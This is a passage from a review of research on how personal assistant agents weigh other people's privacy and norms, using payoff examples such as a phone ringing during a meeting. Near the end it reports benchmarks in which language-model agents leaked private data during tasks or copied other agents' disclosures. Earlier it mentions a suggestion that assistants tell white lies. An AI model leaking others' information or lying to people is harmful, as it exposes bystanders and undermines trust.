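| Second agreement | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Prediction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

The example comes from the paper, which lists 0.2 for safety in the last row, although its formula gives 0.1. A statistical model then calculates a weight for each of the five predictions.

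The rule rewards similarity, not support for what the user cares about most. This user ranks safety highest, and the second agreement supports safety more. But the safety prediction favours the first agreement, because its value of 0.2 is closer to 0.3 than the second agreement's 0.5 is.

Kayal and colleagues tested the method on 396 adults recruited online, who played either a parent or an eight-year-old child. Participants wrote requests for eight scenarios and, when two requests conflicted, chose which one the app should follow. About a third of the planned conflicts never arose because participants wrote something else, which left 1,067 choices.

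| Information used to predict the choice | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Which agreement was newer | 68.4% |
| Which was newer, and values | 75.1% |
| Which was newer, and whether each required or forbade sharing | 77.6% |
| All three | 77.9% |

Values helped, but they added only 0.3 percentage points once the model included which agreement required sharing. People tended to prefer the newer agreement and the one that required sharing. The layout may partly explain the preference for newer agreements, because the newer one always appeared on the right.

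Real people made these choices, though in imaginary situations. Both requests in each conflict came from the same person, so the study shows how Paul might choose between two of his own wishes, but not how an app should choose between Paul's wishes and Mary's. Kayal and colleagues expected the second problem to depend partly on who has authority over whom, and left it for later work.

### Designing for people other than the owner

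Arnor is a method that helps programmers take other people into account from the start. The programmer lists everyone the assistant affects, including people who never use it, along with their goals. The programmer then identifies when those goals matter, writes down the norms and likely reactions, and decides which norm takes priority when two conflict. For Alice's phone, the programmer might rank the commitment to coworkers above a friend's ordinary call but below an emergency.

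Ajmeri and colleagues tested Arnor on 30 computer science students, who each built a phone-ringing app. One group used Arnor and the other used Xipho, an older method that has no step for norms. Students using Arnor took 13.27 hours on average, against 17.72 with Xipho, but the quality of their designs did not differ significantly. The researchers then ran the finished apps in simulated meetings. Apps from the two groups followed norms about equally often, but the Arnor apps drew fewer negative reactions in three of four situations. The study is mild evidence that Arnor saves programmers time, but it did not test whether people would like living with the apps.

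### Protecting the person who would lose most

In *Elessar*, a later system (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020), the assistant itself weighs people's values. In the paper's example, a student called Frank has promised his mother, Grace, to share his location when he is away from home. He also likes to post where he is. In Times Square he meets his uncle Harold, who does not want anyone to publish his whereabouts, and sharing Frank's location would reveal Harold's.

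The assistant starts with numbers for how well each option serves each person's pleasure, privacy, recognition and security, and a weight for how much the person cares about each. Harold's privacy has a weight of 4, while Frank's pleasure and recognition have weights of 2 each. For every value, the loss is zero under the best option for that value, equal to the full weight under the worst, and in proportion in between. The assistant then calculates the sum of all the losses, S, and the largest single loss, R, and combines them:

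`Q = k(S − Smin)/(Smax − Smin) + (1 − k)(R − Rmin)/(Rmax − Rmin)`

The assistant chooses the option with the lowest Q, unless the best options are so close that it may choose any of them. The number k sets the balance between the total loss and the largest single loss, and is 0.5 in the example.

| Who sees the location | Frank's losses | Harold's losses | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
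| Friends they have in common | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

Telling everyone has the smallest total loss, but the assistant tells only Grace, because that avoids Harold's large loss of privacy.

The paper describes R as the worst loss to an individual, following the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a fair society should do the best it can for whoever is worst off, but it calculates R as the largest loss on a single value. Frank loses 5 in total if only Grace sees the location, but R is 2 because his losses are spread over three values. If R were the largest total loss to any one person, it would be 5 for telling Grace and 4 for telling everyone, and the assistant would publish the location. The rule protects Harold in this example because he cares so much about one value.

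To test the rule, the researchers surveyed 58 university students, 81% of them men, about what they would share in places such as a library, a bar and a drug rehabilitation centre. They converted the answers into numbers and gave these to 580 simulated assistants.

| How the assistants chose | Average outcome | Outcome for the worst-off person |
|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 |
| Only the owner's values | 1.226 | −1.138 |
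| Most restrictive option | 1.065 | −1.554 |
| Most popular option | 1.276 | −1.154 |

Elessar roughly halved the worst-off person's loss compared with assistants that considered only their owners. Always choosing the most restrictive option was worst on both measures, because withholding a location can also do harm, as when a family is waiting for news during a hurricane. The preferences came from people, but the outcomes are simulated, and no respondent reported being happier with Elessar's choices.

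### Explaining why the phone rang

Alice's coworkers might not mind the interruption if they knew about the accident. Ajmeri and colleagues used the payoffs above to test Poros, a system in which an assistant that breaks a norm reveals the circumstances. The other assistants then work out what they would have done in the same position, and react negatively only if they would have acted differently.

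Suppose Charlie and Dave agree that they would have answered. In the model, each then gets 1 if Alice answers and −1 if she ignores the call. The total for ringing rises from 0 to 4, and the total for silence falls from 0.5 to −3.5.

The researchers simulated societies of 250 or 1,000 assistants whose owners moved between homes, parties, meetings, a library and an emergency room. Some assistants followed fixed norms and chose at random when two conflicted. Others learned from negative reactions alone, and the rest used Poros. People considered about 52% of actions acceptable with fixed norms, 61% to 64% with assistants that learned only from reactions, and 82% to 83% with Poros.

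Part of this gain comes from the choice of payoffs. Without an explanation, a coworker always loses 1 when a phone rings in a meeting, but with an accepted explanation the coworker gains 1, as if the phone had never rung. The simulation therefore assumes, without testing, that an accepted explanation removes the annoyance completely. Real coworkers may forgive an interruption and still lose their train of thought.

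Poros assistants also always reveal the circumstances, which the researchers acknowledge threatens privacy. Bob may not want Alice's whole office to hear about his accident. The researchers suggest that later systems could reveal less or even tell white lies, such as saying that a relative is in hospital instead of rehab. But if coworkers knew that assistants might lie, they would have less reason to accept any explanation.

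### Giving the norm instead of the circumstances

In *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh, 2022), the assistant names the norms behind its choice instead of all the circumstances. Each assistant stores its norms as if-then rules, such as "if the call is urgent, ring", and learns how much reward each rule tends to bring. It creates new rules by combining successful ones or by adding and removing conditions, and deletes rules that perform badly.

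When Bob calls, Alice's assistant finds all the rules that apply. "Ring for urgent calls" and "ring for friends" support ringing, while "ignore calls in meetings" supports silence. The assistant takes the action whose rules have the higher combined value. If it rings, it gives the first two rules as its reason. Charlie's assistant considers only the rules in this explanation that it also follows. It may not follow the rule about friends, but it still accepts the explanation if it values the rule about urgent calls more highly than the one about meetings. If it rejects the explanation, it reacts negatively, and Alice's assistant revises the value of its own rules in response.

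The simulation ran eight times per setting, for 10,000 steps each time, with payoffs taken mostly from Poros. The percentages show how often the people affected considered an action acceptable.

| How owners weigh other people | Fixed norms | Learned norms, no explanations | Learned norms with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 27.1% | 55.7% | 88.8% |
| Only themselves | 27.1% | 49.2% | 68.5% |
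| Only others | 27.1% | 69.7% | 77.5% |
| A mixture of all three | 27.0% | 57.6% | 77.7% |

In a separate comparison after 3,000 steps, this method and Poros did about equally well, at 73.8% and 74.3%. Naming norms revealed about 20% less of the circumstances.

In the society with the best score, where assistants explained their decisions to one another, the norm that spread was "always ring". Without explanations, assistants learned more careful rules, such as ringing for urgent calls or for people the owner knows. With explanations, most assistants learned to expect phones to ring everywhere, so they accepted one another's reasons, and the model counted an accepted interruption as pleasant. A score of 88.8% therefore shows that people agreed, even if phones rang during meetings. If Charlie values silence but his assistant has learned to accept every excuse, his annoyance will not show in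 the score.

### Hints and warnings

Coworkers can also respond to a ringing phone without formal punishment, for example by frowning. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) simulates three reactions: a sanction, a spoken warning that a sanction may follow, and a hint such as coldness. In the simulated pandemic, the norm was that infected people should stay out of public places, and the sanction was forced quarantine.

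Each agent learned by trial and error which actions benefited it. It treated a warning as 50% of an actual sanction and a hint, such as a frown, as 30%. If a sanction is a loss of 1 and taking a casual call from a friend is worth 0.5 to Alice, she would still gain by answering if she expected only a frown, which is a loss of 0.3. A warning would cancel the gain, and a certain sanction would outweigh it.

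The Nest system combines sanctions with hints. The researchers compared it with a separate society that used spoken warnings. They kept the total number of reactions the same in every society that used them. Each simulation had 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start.

| Reactions | Infected agents who stayed home | Vaccinated | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 82.4% | 41.0% |
| Sanctions | 96% | 36.7% | 19.8% |
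| Sanctions and warnings | 95% | 35.3% | 20.8% |
| Sanctions and expressed emotions | 95% | 32.7% | 29.1% |
| Sanctions and hints (Nest) | 99% | 93.6% | 2.1% |

Nest had far fewer deaths, but it hardly changed how many infected agents obeyed the norm. Much of the difference probably comes from vaccination, which the norm did not require. Vaccination was also common with no reactions, so hints do not fully explain it. Nest agents also received an extra reward or penalty representing pleasure or guilt, which agents in the society with warnings did not.

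The results are a reason to try milder reactions before fines or removal, but they come entirely from simulation. Tzeng and colleagues assume that every reaction is honest and that agents can interpret it. In a real meeting, Alice might wrongly think Charlie was frowning at his laptop.

### Do language models respect other people's information?

An assistant built on a language model may already recognise that Bob's accident is private. In *IDP-Bench*, Hussain, Vincent and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of understanding with 97 short scenarios in which one person could share data that also concerned others, such as a group photo, a contact list or chat messages. They asked eight open models, six from Qwen2.5 and two from Llama 3.1, who the data was about, whether it belonged to several people, and whether sharing it would be appropriate.

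Six of the eight models recognised that data belonged to several people more than 90% of the time, but seven scored below 74% at identifying the other people whose information was at stake. Five scored below 77% at judging whether to share. Larger models were better at judging whether to share, but the wording of the question affected the answers.

The correct answer to every question about sharing was no, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. The test can identify models that approve of harmful sharing, but not models that are too cautious to tell Grace where Frank is. The tested models also date from 2024, and newer assistants may do much better.

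Models are also better at answering questions about privacy than at protecting it. Hussain and colleagues describe an earlier test, PrivacyLens, in which leading models leaked private information in more than 25% of interactions when they carried out tasks. The models' answers to questions about privacy did not reliably predict their behaviour. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) also describes this gap, and *PrivacyFlow* (2026) reviews further evidence that models disclose sensitive facts even after showing that they understand the limits on sharing them.

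Newer tests measure agents' behaviour directly. *Capable but Careless* (2026) introduces a test in which agents operate several apps and must share some information while withholding the rest, so an agent cannot succeed by refusing everything. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents became more likely to treat sensitive facts as shareable after seeing other agents disclose information. The same could happen in systems like Poros, where assistants constantly reveal their owners' circumstances to one another.

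IDP-Bench cannot show whether explicit norms would work better than instructions alone, because its prompts contained only the scenario, a question and directions for formatting the answer. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), like Mondl and colleagues, argues for checking norms outside the model. The closest to a direct comparison is Abdullah X's experiment on confidential files, in which a detailed instruction did as well as the stronger guard. However, each file in that experiment had one clear restriction. A norm such as "share Bob's news only with people he would want to know" leaves much more to judgement, whether a model or a separate program applies it.

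### Comparing one person's loss with another's

In the phone example, missing an emergency call counts as a harm of 1 to Bob, and hearing a phone ring counts as a harm of 1 to Charlie. Mild annoyance to two coworkers can therefore outweigh the needs of a man who has just crashed his car. A wider scale would fix this case, but somebody would still have to decide how many interruptions equal one missed emergency call.

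Elessar's rule has the same problem. Suppose it treated each person's payoff from the phone call as one value and gave all these values equal weight. With only two options, anyone who didn't get the option they preferred would lose 1, however much they cared. Alice and Bob would each lose 1 if the phone stayed silent, and Charlie and Dave would if it rang, so the options would tie. The strength of people's preferences would count only through the weights, which somebody also has to set.

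Combining several ethical principles might catch some of these mistakes. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, note that a single principle can give unintuitive results and that principles may conflict. For example, adding up payoffs favours Charlie and Dave, while a rule that protects whoever would be worst off ranks ringing and silence equally, because somebody gets −1 either way.

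A norm that emergencies come before meetings would settle this case without calculation, but it would also give callers a reason to exaggerate. By the same payoffs, a friend with a casual call gains 0.5 if Alice answers and loses 0.5 if she doesn't, so falsely claiming urgency could improve the friend's payoff by 1. In the Arnor example, Bob's assistant reports that his call is urgent. Alice's assistant would need some way to check such reports, or at least to remember who had made false ones.

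### An owner who wants to come first

Alice may well expect an assistant on her own phone to favour her, and a small bias is enough to change the result. If her payoffs count w times as much as anyone else's, ringing totals w − 1 and silence totals 1 − 0.5w, so the phone rings if w is greater than 4/3. For a casual call from a friend, w would have to be greater than 6.

The simulations differ on how much harm selfish owners do. In Poros, societies of selfish owners did almost as well as societies that weighed everyone equally, because answering a call usually benefits both the owner and the caller. Societies that put coworkers' interests first did much worse, with 48% of actions considered acceptable, because phones stayed silent when they should have rung. In Agrawal and colleagues' simulation, selfish owners lowered the share of actions considered acceptable from 88.8% to 68.5%. The result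 depends on who benefits from the selfish choice, and Harold does not benefit when a selfish owner posts his location.

Elessar does not report owners' outcomes separately, so its results do not show what Alice would give up by using a fair assistant. Ajmeri and colleagues also warn that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones. If everyone else's assistant protects the worst-off person, an owner could gain by overstating their own potential loss.

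A workplace could set norms for assistants' conduct, such as no ringing in meetings except for emergencies, because outsiders can observe whether a phone rings but not how much weight an assistant gives its owner. Each owner could still choose the weights within those limits. Alice would also know in advance when her assistant would stop favoring her.

### Guessing values from little data

All these methods require information about what people care about, and the people affected may never have used the assistant. Kayal and colleagues found that participants largely agreed about which values an agreement supported. Replacing each person's own ratings of the agreements with the group's average did not make predictions worse (74.4% correct, against 72.3%). An app could therefore use average ratings and ask each user only about their general values. However, the researchers seem to have measured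 accuracy on the same choices they used to fit the models, so it might be lower for new users.

In *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms*, Serramia, Seymour and colleagues (2023) predict a person's privacy preferences from those of other users, the way a shop recommends books. The assistant can adopt the predictions directly or offer them as suggestions.

Suggestions seem safer, because these predictions are least reliable for people with unusual needs. Most people may be happy for friends to know where they are, but someone hiding from a violent former partner is not. *Say Something Else* (2026) cites evidence that people with different experiences and preferences often disagree about what violates privacy.

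An assistant could ask Harold before publishing, but Alice's assistant has only a few seconds before Bob hangs up. It could vibrate instead of ringing and show her that the call is urgent, so she could decide whether to leave the room. The payoff tables omit this option and allow only answering and ignoring.
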